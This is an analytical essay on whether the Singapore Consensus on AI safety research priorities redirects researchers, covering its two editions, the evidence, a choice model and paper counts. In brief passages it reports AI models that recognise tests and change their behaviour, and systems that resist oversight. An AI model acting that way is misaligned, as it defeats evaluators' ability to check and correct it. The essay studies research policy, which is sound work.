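# Do international consensus research agendas change what AI safety researchers work on?

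## The documents and what it would mean for them to change research

A consensus research agenda is a list of research topics that experts from several countries and institutions jointly call important. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems reliable, secure and under human control, and its best-known consensus agenda is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere wrote it with company researchers and government officials. The first edition appeared in May 2025 and the second in July 2026.

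People who write consensus research agendas hope to change what researchers work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hope that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "can inform research funding". They describe the meeting behind it as an attempt to draw public and private investment into safety research, which they believe receives far less than work on making AI more capable. If a list of priorities can do that, a two-day meeting is a very cheap way for a government to get more safety research. If it cannot, officials who cite the list as progress are mistaking a document for research. Even a list that changed research might have a limited effect on safety. The contributors note that better science may not be the main bottleneck, since researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents.

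### How the 2025 edition came about

The Consensus was written partly for diplomatic reasons. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reported that Singapore's government called its own conference before the next summit, which was a year away in India. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to write the Consensus, told Davies that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The Consensus could correct that impression without changing what any researcher works on.

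According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft and sent it to all participants before they met. The committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, at the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE). Participants also commented in writing, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. Most of the content was probably in the draft already, since the finished edition came out on 8 May, only twelve days after the meeting.

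The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of the government AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore. All of them took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything. The same applies to the funders and ministries whose staff attended.

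Song and colleagues drew the topics from work that others had already published. Their main source was the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence that Bengio chairs. They name thirteen further sources, five of them from institutions that carry out, fund or guide safety work:

- the UK AI Security Institute's priority research areas for its Challenge Fund, a grant programme
- Anthropic's recommended directions for safety research
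- Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence
- OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety and alignment
- guidelines on the misuse of powerful models from NIST, the American standards agency

The other eight are surveys, reviews and position papers. The two from 2021 are a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety by Hendrycks and colleagues and a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models by Weidinger and colleagues. The two from 2023 are a survey of alignment research by Ji and colleagues and a review of trustworthy AI by Li and colleagues. The four from 2024 are a paper on foundational challenges in the safety of language models by Anwar and colleagues, one on extreme risks by Bengio and colleagues, one on open problems in technical AI governance by Reuel and colleagues, and MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks.

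The effects of the Consensus are hard to trace because it drew on earlier work. An Anthropic researcher who takes up a topic from the list in 2026 may be following Anthropic's own agenda, which the committee used as a source.

### What is in it

Song and colleagues cover technical research on general-purpose AI but not policy research. They sort the topics into three areas based on defence in depth, the principle of using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not become a disaster.

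Risk assessment means finding out how likely and severe a harm is. One topic in this area is the uplift study, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task, such as a cyberattack, with an AI system's help than without it.

Development is about building systems that behave as intended, and it includes research on tamper resistance. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it, and a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful data often undid the protections available in 2025.

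Control covers what operators and society can do once a system is in use. One topic is how a less capable system might supervise a more capable one (scalable oversight), for instance with extra computing power or by having several strong systems debate one another.

Most entries are a paragraph or two long and describe the problem, some of what researchers have tried, and a few directions for future work. They set no budgets or deadlines. Some topics are also labeled "area of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors gain from sharing while giving up little. The precedent is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information while they compete for orders. Carefully defined risk thresholds and shared records of serious AI incidents both get the label. The writers are more cautious about methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a model, which a company or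 country might have good reason to keep to itself.

The second exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries, and the second edition followed in July. The new steering committee had fourteen members, including all eight from the 2025 planning committee. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI were among the new members. One of the lead writers was also from Concordia AI. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area and comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, but its purpose and general method are the same as in 2025.

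### Agendas, evidence reports and political statements

Overlapping groups of scientists also produce international evidence reports, which set out what is known, and political statements, which ask governments to act. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence report. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a political statement made in Venice that year, in which participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists, proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness. The AGORA policy database lists an earlier statement from the Dialogues, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial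 Intelligence (IDAIS)* of March 2024, under documents that apply mainly to government. A research agenda, by contrast, is meant for people who choose research topics or fund them.

The three are easy to mix up because some of the same people worked on them. The participants' page of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. He was also a senior adviser to the 2026 evidence report and a member of the steering committee for the 2026 Consensus. A minister who justifies a new programme by saying that the world's scientists have called for it could mean any of these documents, or none in particular.

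### Uptake, additionality and relabelling

An invented example helps clarify what "changing research" would mean. In March 2026, the science ministry of a mid-sized country opens a 10 million euro grant call for research on tamper resistance in open-weight models. The call cites the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus as a reason for choosing the topic.

*Uptake* is the visible use of an agenda, such as a citation, in a funding call, strategy or similar document. Anyone who can read the document can confirm it.

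*Additionality* is work that nobody would have done, or would have done as soon, without the agenda. Identifying it requires knowing what the ministry would have done otherwise. Suppose officials had already set aside 6 million euros for this topic and planned to open the call in September 2026, and the Consensus persuaded the minister to add 4 million and start six months earlier. A reader of the call would credit the agenda with all 10 million euros, but its actual effect was to add 4 million and make the other 6 million available six months earlier.

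*Relabelling* means describing already planned work in the words of a new priority list. Perhaps the officials fixed the sum and the opening date in 2024, and someone added the citation in the last round of drafting. In that case, the Consensus changed only one sentence. The published call would read the same if the Consensus had changed the plans themselves, so its text can't show which happened.

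The same question applies to grant recipients. A laboratory that has studied tamper resistance since 2023 may get a grant and carry on as before. Even if the ministry would not otherwise have spent the money, the grant may add little research on tamper resistance unless the laboratory hires people it could not otherwise have paid or drops another project to make room.

Relabelling existing work can still be useful. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists "a common language for international collaboration" among the things the Consensus offers governments. Two ministries that describe their existing programmes in the same words may discover that they are paying for the same work, which could lead to changes later. But the organisers want more than a common language. On the conference's web page, SCAI's *The Singapore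 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they write of prioritising research areas and spurring international research collaboration, both of which require somebody to do something different.

### Four checks for a claimed effect

Nobody can run 2025 again without the Consensus, so direct proof of additionality is out of reach in most cases. Four questions still separate strong claims from weak ones:

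1. Did the supposed effect come after the document?
2. Does it mention the document?
3. Does its content match something distinctive in the document?
4. Does another cause explain it equally well?

Timing rules out a surprising number of apparent cases of influence. The priority areas of the UK's Challenge Fund resemble the Consensus's topics, but Song and colleagues cite those areas as a source, so the influence ran from the funder to the list. The relevant date is when a funder made its decision, which can be much earlier than the announcement. A large grant call that opened in June 2025 had very likely been in preparation before April. However, participants read the draft before the meeting and could have acted on it before publication. The host's dates also need checking, since IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* places the first exchange in May 2025, the month of publication,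 when the meeting itself was on 26 April. The second edition is only three months old in October 2026, so almost any effect observable by now would have to come from the first.

Mentions of these documents are the easiest evidence to search for, but they show little beyond uptake, because officials cite prestigious documents to support decisions they have already made. The absence of a mention also proves little, since a programme manager who attended the discussion in Singapore may adopt an idea from it without citing the source.

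The match in content is harder to judge because the committee assembled the list from earlier ones. A call for research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, would match the Consensus, but it would match a 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues just as well. That paper consists entirely of open problems in the subject, and Song and colleagues cite it in their own passage on interpretability. Agreement on the three areas is even weaker evidence, since they overlap and together cover most of technical AI safety. A project that borrowed the particular way the Consensus arranges or labels its topics would be stronger evidence. If institutes in two rival countries chose a joint project because it was an area of mutual interest, and said so, that would be better evidence than a dozen new grants for interpretability. It would still not be conclusive, because the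 Consensus took that idea from an April 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate in AI safety.

The hardest part of showing that an agenda changed research is ruling out other causes. The 2026 edition lists defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks among its urgent topics, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite, among other developments, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. Funders follow the same news, so if spending on cyber defence rises after July 2026, the most likely explanation is that the model's abilities alarmed both groups at about the same time.

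Sometimes a change in research that seems to come from the Consensus may instead come from a person who contributed to it. Contributors to the 2025 edition included David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The edition's passage on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety relies on a 2024 paper whose first author is Dalrymple. If ARIA announced new money for that kind of work and cited the Consensus, the claim that the Consensus led to the funding would pass the tests of timing, mention and content, even though the idea might have come from ARIA in the first place. Settling the question would require a budget line, draft call or minutes from before April 2025 showing what ARIA already planned to do, and funders seldom publish such documents.

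## How a shared list could redirect researchers, and how it could fail to

Anyone who claims that a list changed research should be able to explain how. A list could do this in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### Five routes from a list to changed work

A shared list could redirect researchers most directly through funding. A funder opens a call on one of the listed topics, and researchers who want the grant take it up. Bengio and colleagues tried to make this easier in 2026 by adding a note for policymakers that sorts the research directions into seven policy areas, including child safety, open-weight models and AI agents in the economy. An official responsible for child safety can read in the note that experts want shared filters to keep abuse material out of training data. But she might also decide to spend less on research, because the same page describes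 the science as fairly mature and lists standards and adoption among the main obstacles.

If a shared list redirected researchers through funding, the evidence would be a grant call on a topic the funder had not supported before, followed by papers from grant holders who used to work on something else. The papers matter more than the call. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of how science policy shapes what scientists study, conclude that funders' priorities do affect research, but that "window dressing" also plays an important role in applications. Grants can even tie people to their old subjects, because selection panels favour proposals that build on an applicant's earlier work. Some researchers get round this by using money from an existing grant to start a new line of work. A call on tamper resistance may therefore go mostly to people who already study it, while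 some newcomers work on it under unrelated grants. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, lists four kinds of response to a change in funding: researchers can adapt the research itself, try to change the funding environment, look for money in other ways, or use what they have differently.

A list can also help an official who already wants a programme but can't get it approved. Suppose a finance ministry has twice refused a civil servant money to study how people might lose control of advanced AI, because the idea sounded like science fiction. On her third attempt she attaches a list that Chinese and American scientists wrote together, and the ministry agrees. The political scientist Christina Boswell calls using research to back up an existing preference "substantiating use". In *The political functions of expert knowledge*, Boswell (2008) argues that organisations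 are just as likely to value expertise for this purpose, or for the legitimacy it lends them, as for help in making decisions. Writing for the University of Edinburgh, she says that research in the immigration policy she studied was probably used mostly in these two ways, but that such uses may be less common in more technical fields.

Substantiating use can still produce additional research, as in the example, where the programme would not have existed without the document. But an official whose programme was never in danger would cite the document in the same way. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, warns that attempts to document research impact are far more likely to pick up symbolic uses than real changes of policy. Two versions of the same proposal, one that the ministry rejected before May 2025 and one that it approved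 afterwards, would be much better evidence than a citation if the Consensus were the main difference between them.

Newcomers might use a list to choose their first topic, and AI safety researchers have long written lists with them in mind. Google Brain and its co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone in setting concrete research objectives in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has an appendix of empirical research directions to orient new researchers. The online overview *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* is meant to help students and established researchers who are thinking of moving into a new area.

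A doctoral student without a thesis topic risks little by taking one from a list, provided it lies within her own discipline. Changing discipline is riskier, even at that stage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who try to change discipline are penalised in PhD admissions, and that those who enrol are less likely to graduate. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. So a computer science student can probably take up tamper resistance without much trouble, but a biologist who wants a doctorate in computer science to study AI-assisted bioweapons may need a letter from a computer science researcher more than a list of topics.

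This effect should be most visible in thesis proposals and first papers. Newcomers' topics should move towards the list, while those of established researchers stay much the same. The shift will take time to show, since a student who read the first edition in May 2025 and started a doctorate that autumn is only a year into it in October 2026.

Rival countries could use a list to coordinate. A laboratory in Beijing and one in Boston might each work on methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement if it expected the other to do the same and its own government not to object. A list with contributors from both countries could create those expectations even if it brought neither laboratory any money. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views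 or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue those goals jointly. Its example of coordination is a statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul, and its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. By these definitions the Consensus is coordination, which may or may not lead to collaboration.

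Bucknall and colleagues list four reasons for governments to be wary of going further: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. For instance, estimating how much damage AI-enabled hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require telling the partner how that infrastructure works. Sharing has been possible where the secrets were easy to leave out. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

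On these grounds, Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on joint infrastructure or evaluations of AI systems. If the Consensus helps rivals coordinate, the first signs should therefore be parallel or joint projects on verification and protocols, with documents on each side that refer to the other's work. A new safety paper with American and Chinese authors would not be enough evidence, because China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. A project between state-backed institutes would be stronger evidence, because the two governments have cooperated much less.

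Finally, a shared vocabulary could make joint work easier. The glossary in both editions of the Consensus defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Two institutes that used these words differently could agree to validate a model together and later find out that they had run different tests. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that if countries agreed on what counts as an AI incident, they could build monitoring systems with compatible records.

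If the vocabulary made a difference, the glossary's definitions should appear in test protocols and reporting forms from several countries, and the institutes should be able to compare their results directly. Shared words alone would prove little. Gläser and Laudel describe how scientists use vague "umbrella terms" to win support, and how these terms can suggest a common effort where none exists. They cite a study of materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in which researchers who shared a label remained rooted in their original disciplines. Song and colleagues say that the definitions in the Consensus only specify how the document uses each term, and they do not claim that these are better than anyone else's.

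### Why nothing may follow

The Consensus has no budget, so it can increase spending on the research it lists only if a funder decides to provide the money. A funder with a fixed budget would also have to take that money from something else, and the list doesn't give the funder authority to do that.

Many contributors already do the work that the list names. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues included metrics for the automation of AI research and development among their priorities. One contributor, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, was also the first author of "Measuring AI R&D Automation", a paper from March 2026, two months before the Singapore meeting. If Chan publishes more on the subject next year, the papers will match the list and come after it, but he was clearly interested in the subject already.

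Changing topic is also hard. Someone who has spent six years on interpretability has code, trained students and a reputation among reviewers, and much of this is worth less in another subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that such switching costs are large in American biomedical research. Funders do little to cover them. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

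### A simple choice model

A small model shows how switching costs determine what a list can do. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A researcher gives each topic a value, which includes money and standing as well as interest, and subtracts a switching cost from any topic she doesn't already work on. The list adds a bonus to some or all topics. She moves if

*value of the new topic + its bonus − switching cost > value of the current topic + its bonus.*

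Researcher 1 works on AI safety topic A, which is worth 10 to her. Topic B, also in AI safety, is worth 9 to her, and she would lose 3 by switching to it. Researcher 2 works outside AI safety on something worth 10 to him. He is considering topic A, which is worth 12 to him, and he would also lose 3 by switching.

| | Researcher 1 stays on A | Researcher 1 moves to B | Researcher 2 stays outside | Researcher 2 enters A |
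|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| List adds 2 to every safety topic | 12 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| List adds 5 to B alone | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Without a list, both researchers stay where they are. A list that adds 2 to every safety topic brings Researcher 2 into the field (11 against 10) but leaves Researcher 1 on A (12 against 8). A larger uniform bonus would not move her either, because it would raise A and B equally. She moves only if the list's bonus for B exceeds its bonus for A by more than 4, for example if it adds 5 to B alone (11 against 10). Researcher 2's present work gets no bonus, so any bonus above 1 for topic A is enough to bring him in.

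An unselective list can therefore enlarge a field by bringing in people or money from outside, without redirecting effort from some of its topics to others. A selective list can redirect effort without enlarging the field, as in the last row, where Researcher 1 changes topic and Researcher 2 stays out.

Either effect could be good for safety, but a government that wants more work on tamper resistance should not expect to get it from a list that presents every topic as equally important. A change in a topic's share of all papers also doesn't prove that any researcher switched topics. If most newcomers are software engineers who find evaluations the easiest subject to enter, the share of papers on evaluations will rise even if the list gave no topic priority and no existing researcher switched. Detecting redirection therefore requires tracking people who were already in the field.

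The five routes affect different parts of the model. New grants raise a topic's value, whether the funder took the idea from the list or an official used the list to defend a programme. Newcomers have low switching costs, so a small bonus can decide their choice. A shared vocabulary lowers switching costs by making it easier to join somebody else's project. Coordination changes what researchers expect others to work on. Suppose B is worth 9 to Researcher 1 if she works on it alone but 14 if a foreign laboratory takes it up too. If the list convinces her that the other laboratory will do so, moving is worth 14 − 3 = 11 to her, and she changes topic even though nobody has offered her money.

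Economists have built more detailed versions of this model. Myers uses scientists' decisions to apply for grants to infer how they weigh the chance of funding against the cost of adjusting their research. *A Quest for Knowledge*, a theoretical paper, models a researcher who chooses a question and how much effort to put into it, at a cost that depends on how novel the question is. The switching cost in this section is cruder because it depends only on what the researcher did before.

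The model leaves out employers. Myers notes that most scientists at public and non-profit institutions choose their own topics with little oversight, but in a company a manager may assign them. An engineer there might prefer B and still spend the year on A. For the list to change her work, her manager would have to agree with it, and the manager could then move a whole team at once.

It also leaves out limited computing power. Researcher 1 might stay on A even if B were worth 14 to her, enough to make moving worthwhile, because her university can't afford the experiments on large models that B requires. Researcher 2 might enter A and have to share a full computing cluster with everyone already working on A. The field would then have gained a researcher but could run no more experiments than before.

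## Whether the texts choose between topics

A list of research topics can redirect researchers already in AI safety only if it favours some topics over others, so it matters what the Singapore Consensus leaves out and what it puts first.

### The lowest-common-denominator objection

A sceptic might say that a list written by rivals can't choose between topics. The argument goes like this:

1. Rivals will agree on a list only if it drops nobody's topic.
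2. A list that drops nothing gives no guidance to someone with a fixed budget.
3. Such a list still lends prestige to every topic on it, so researchers can cite it in support of whatever they were already doing.

If all three claims are true, researchers will cite the Consensus often and relabel a lot of their work, but the Consensus won't change which safety topics they study.

The first edition gives the sceptic some support. Song and colleagues write that they "attempted to be inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions". But rivalry between countries may not be the reason for this breadth. Contributors took part as individuals, and neither edition describes a vote or a national veto. Perhaps any list gets long when its writers ask enough specialists what matters. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) splits technical research on AI reliability and security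 into 105 areas, from data-centre security to whole-brain emulation. Eight people wrote it, with no governments to satisfy, after consulting about 15 experts.

The contributors also kept a subject on which experts disagree, the risk that people will lose control of AI. In 2025 Song and colleagues reported that some experts found this implausible within the next several years, while others thought it likely. Song and colleagues treated the disagreement as a reason for more research, whereas a lowest common denominator would have left the subject out. In 2026 the new edition listed work on AI systems that resist oversight as one of three critical priorities.

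### What changed between the editions

The best evidence against the first claim is that some topics disappeared. The number of areas rose from three to four, but both editions have 13 main sections, so the writers made room for new material by cutting and merging.

| 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Audits and benchmarks; dangerous capabilities | One section on evaluations, with new passages on worst-case risks and on models that notice they are being tested |
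| Metrology (the science of measurement) | No section |
| System safety; downstream impacts; loss of control; secure evaluation infrastructure | Kept |
| Specification for one stakeholder and for many | One section |
| Tamper resistance, as a passage on robustness | A section on open-weight models |
| Resistance to harmful distillation | No passage |
| Targeted model editing | No section |
| Guaranteed safety by design; formal verification | One section |
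| Interpretability | Kept in part, with a new passage on the cognitive science of models |
| Model organisms | No section |
| Off-switches and override protocols | No passages in the main report; related principles in the companion report |
| Scalable oversight; non-agentic guardrails | Kept |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations; containment | No passages of their own |
| Monitoring of the AI ecosystem, under control | Moved to societal resilience |
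| Societal resilience, in one paragraph | A fourth area with three sections |
| No separate sections on agents | Sections on safer agents, on interaction between agents, and on infrastructure and institutions for them |

Some of these cuts affect whole lines of research, including corrigibility (the property that lets an authorised person change an AI system's goals or shut it down), agent foundations (theoretical work on how idealised agents would reason) and model organisms (AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden backdoor, to see whether safety methods can find it). Song and colleagues had called model organisms important and cited a survey that found too little work on them, but a year later the topic had no section.

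Bengio and colleagues do not explain the individual omissions. They might have dropped distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, because developers have conflicting interests in it, as one company can use it to copy another's product. They might also have dropped it for lack of space. At least one cut looks more like a result of editing the text than a judgement about the topic, since the introduction to the 2026 chapter on development still lists model editing among its subjects, but the chapter has no passage on it.

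A consensus can therefore drop topics. But a funder who reads only the second edition can't tell whether the contributors left out model organisms because they thought them less important or because they ran out of room, so the omission gives her little guidance.

The promotion of societal resilience is also a smaller change than it looks in the table of contents. This area covers how society can prepare for AI failures and misuse, and recover from them. Much of it, such as tracing where AI-generated content and harmful models come from, was listed under "control" in 2025, so that part is relabelling in the sense used earlier. The new material includes ways for outside authorities to learn how AI companies use their unreleased models, and institutions for an economy in which AI agents trade and negotiate.

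### What the 2026 edition puts first

Bengio and colleagues name three research priorities as critical in light of the past year:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks, AI-generated sexual abuse material and "nudification", in which a model produces a fake nude image of a real person
- safety for open-weight models, which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones
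- evaluation, alignment and control methods that still work when AI systems resist oversight

The third priority arose because some models can now tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Developers also increasingly use AI to check other AI, so their staff may struggle to understand the checks.

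These priorities place some work above other work, but only broadly. For misuse, the summary refers readers to three of the report's four areas. It doesn't rank the three priorities against each other or give funding amounts. An official with 10 million euros couldn't tell from it whether the money would do more good if it went to research on open-weight models or to tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

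The note for policymakers is more useful for choosing between topics, though that may not have been its purpose. Under each of its seven policy areas, it lists the research that experts consider most urgent, with references to sections of the main report. Counting those references shows which kinds of research would serve several areas at once. Ecosystem monitoring appears under six of the seven areas and system evaluations under five, so an official with no particular policy brief could start with those. But a topic that matters greatly in one area can be more valuable than one that is useful in many.

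Counting only the smallest numbered sections, the main report has 21, and the seven policy areas refer to 16 of them. The other five are truthfulness and honesty, interaction between agents, quantitative verification, the understanding of model behaviour and cognition, and infrastructure for agents. Two of these are only partly missing, because the note mentions testing several agents together and identifying agents online, although it refers to other sections for them. The most surprising omission is the section on model behaviour and cognition, because it contains mechanistic interpretability, one of the most popular subjects in the field.

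The main text is also less positive about interpretability than it was. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that these techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much unique practical value they offer. They have also added a warning that scalable oversight could help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

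These remarks are relevant to the claim about prestige. A grant reviewer could use them to question a proposal, so the 2026 edition doesn't endorse every listed topic equally. But an applicant who works on interpretability can truthfully write that the subject appears in "Global AI Safety Research Priorities", a document with contributors from many countries, and she is unlikely to quote the doubts. The text isn't evidence of whether such a citation impresses reviewers, but almost anyone can use it.

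Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but they write that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the objectives. The three critical priorities may therefore have less support than the list as a whole. Bengio and colleagues don't say who disagreed or about what.

AI agents are the only subject with a report of their own. The companion report is about 30 pages long, against about 40 for the main text, and sets out ten principles for managing their risks. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and under "interruptibility" people must be able to stop it. The other eight are traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, legibility and human oversight. For each, the report describes industry practice and rules from jurisdictions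 including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Giving agents their own report is a clear choice of subject, but the report is mainly addressed to people who build and run them. Researchers would get most from its open problems, especially those in systems of several agents and the supply chains behind them.

### A rough estimate of selectivity

Comparing the 2025 edition's headings with what researchers publish can give an estimate of how much existing work the edition leaves out. One dataset groups 2,328 AI safety papers, accepted at three large machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, into 17 subdomains. The table matches each subdomain to the closest heading or passage in the 2025 edition.

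| Subdomain | Papers | Closest match in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Interpretability |
| Alignment training | 457 | Specification; training and robustness |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Robustness |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Robustness testing |
| Safeguards | 199 | Robustness; system monitoring |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Scalable oversight |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Dangerous capabilities |
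| Monitoring | 53 | System monitoring |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Robustness in multi-agent contexts |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Honesty; loss of control |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Corrigibility and agent foundations |
| Policy and governance | 26 | None: outside the scope |
| Control | 9 | Non-agentic guardrails, which include "AI control" |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Downstream impacts and forecasting |
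| Model organisms | 5 | Model organisms |
| Biorisk | 3 | Dangerous capabilities |
| AI welfare | 2 | None |

Apart from policy research, the only subdomain without a match is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. The closest passage is about how institutions could adapt if AI systems came to act, and perhaps be recognised, as autonomous entities. Agent foundations is mentioned by name.

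That leaves 26 + 2 = 28 of the 2,328 papers (1.2%) without a matching passage in the texts. If the passage on autonomous entities counts as a match for AI welfare, the number falls to 26 (1.1%). Either way, about 99% of the papers have a match.

The second edition also leaves out agent foundations and model organisms. This raises the number of omitted subdomains from two of 17 (12%) to four (24%), and the number of papers in them to 28 + 27 + 5 = 60, or 2.6%. The second edition is therefore more selective, but mainly because it leaves out subjects with few papers.

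The result changes a lot if a funder treats the note for policymakers as the real list of priorities. Interpretability then drops out as well, and 60 + 657 = 717 papers, or 31%, have no place on the list. That is a strong position, and the contributors may not have intended it. They sorted research by policy problem, and interpretability may have dropped out because it helps a little with every problem.

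This mapping is rough. Alignment training has no heading of its own in the 2025 edition, and treating it as unmatched would add 457 papers to those left out. The conference papers also underrepresent subjects that researchers tend to publish elsewhere. More importantly, a match shows only that a paper fits under some heading. The 2025 section on interpretability might favour some kinds of interpretability research over others, and the estimate would miss that. It would also miss topics that the Consensus omits and nobody has yet written about.

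Even so, the estimate supports the sceptic's second claim about the first edition. If 99% of published work already fits under its headings, few researchers would have to stop what they are doing to follow it.

### A survey that does rank

A group that wants to rank topics can do so. O'Brien and colleagues note that the Singapore Consensus and similar overviews do not "explicitly rank research directions", and they worry that without a ranking, money will go to the most visible laboratories and the currently popular approaches. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they asked experts how far they agreed with two statements about each research area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

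- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two average ratings to get a score they call "promise", with a maximum of 25. These are the five highest and five lowest results among the 76 areas with enough ratings:

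| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of new capabilities and task-specific scaling | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
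| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The experts clearly preferred practical tests of dangerous capabilities to theory about why neural networks learn as they do. The survey also ranks separately some topics that the Consensus groups together. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while analyzing individual features and circuits ranked 60th. A funder could use that difference to choose between two interpretability proposals.

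The two scales also show why an area ranks low. Access control and interface hardening scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its combined score of 13.06 placed it 44th. The experts thought the problem was serious but doubted that 10 million dollars would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for this kind of security engineering.

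The ranking is based on few people's ratings. The organisers invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Only three people scored the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the average would have been 13 ÷ 3 = 4.33 and the promise score 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4, which would have put the area sixth. The result for detecting hidden capabilities, which came sixth, is more reliable because it had 16 ratings and the experts agreed about it more closely than about any other area.

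The respondents also rated only areas they knew. This made each rating better informed, but different people judged different areas, and they may have favoured their own. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both scales. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for bias.

Another 29 areas got too few ratings to be ranked. They included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research. Bengio and colleagues made measuring such automation a priority in 2026, so a funder who followed only the survey would have missed it.

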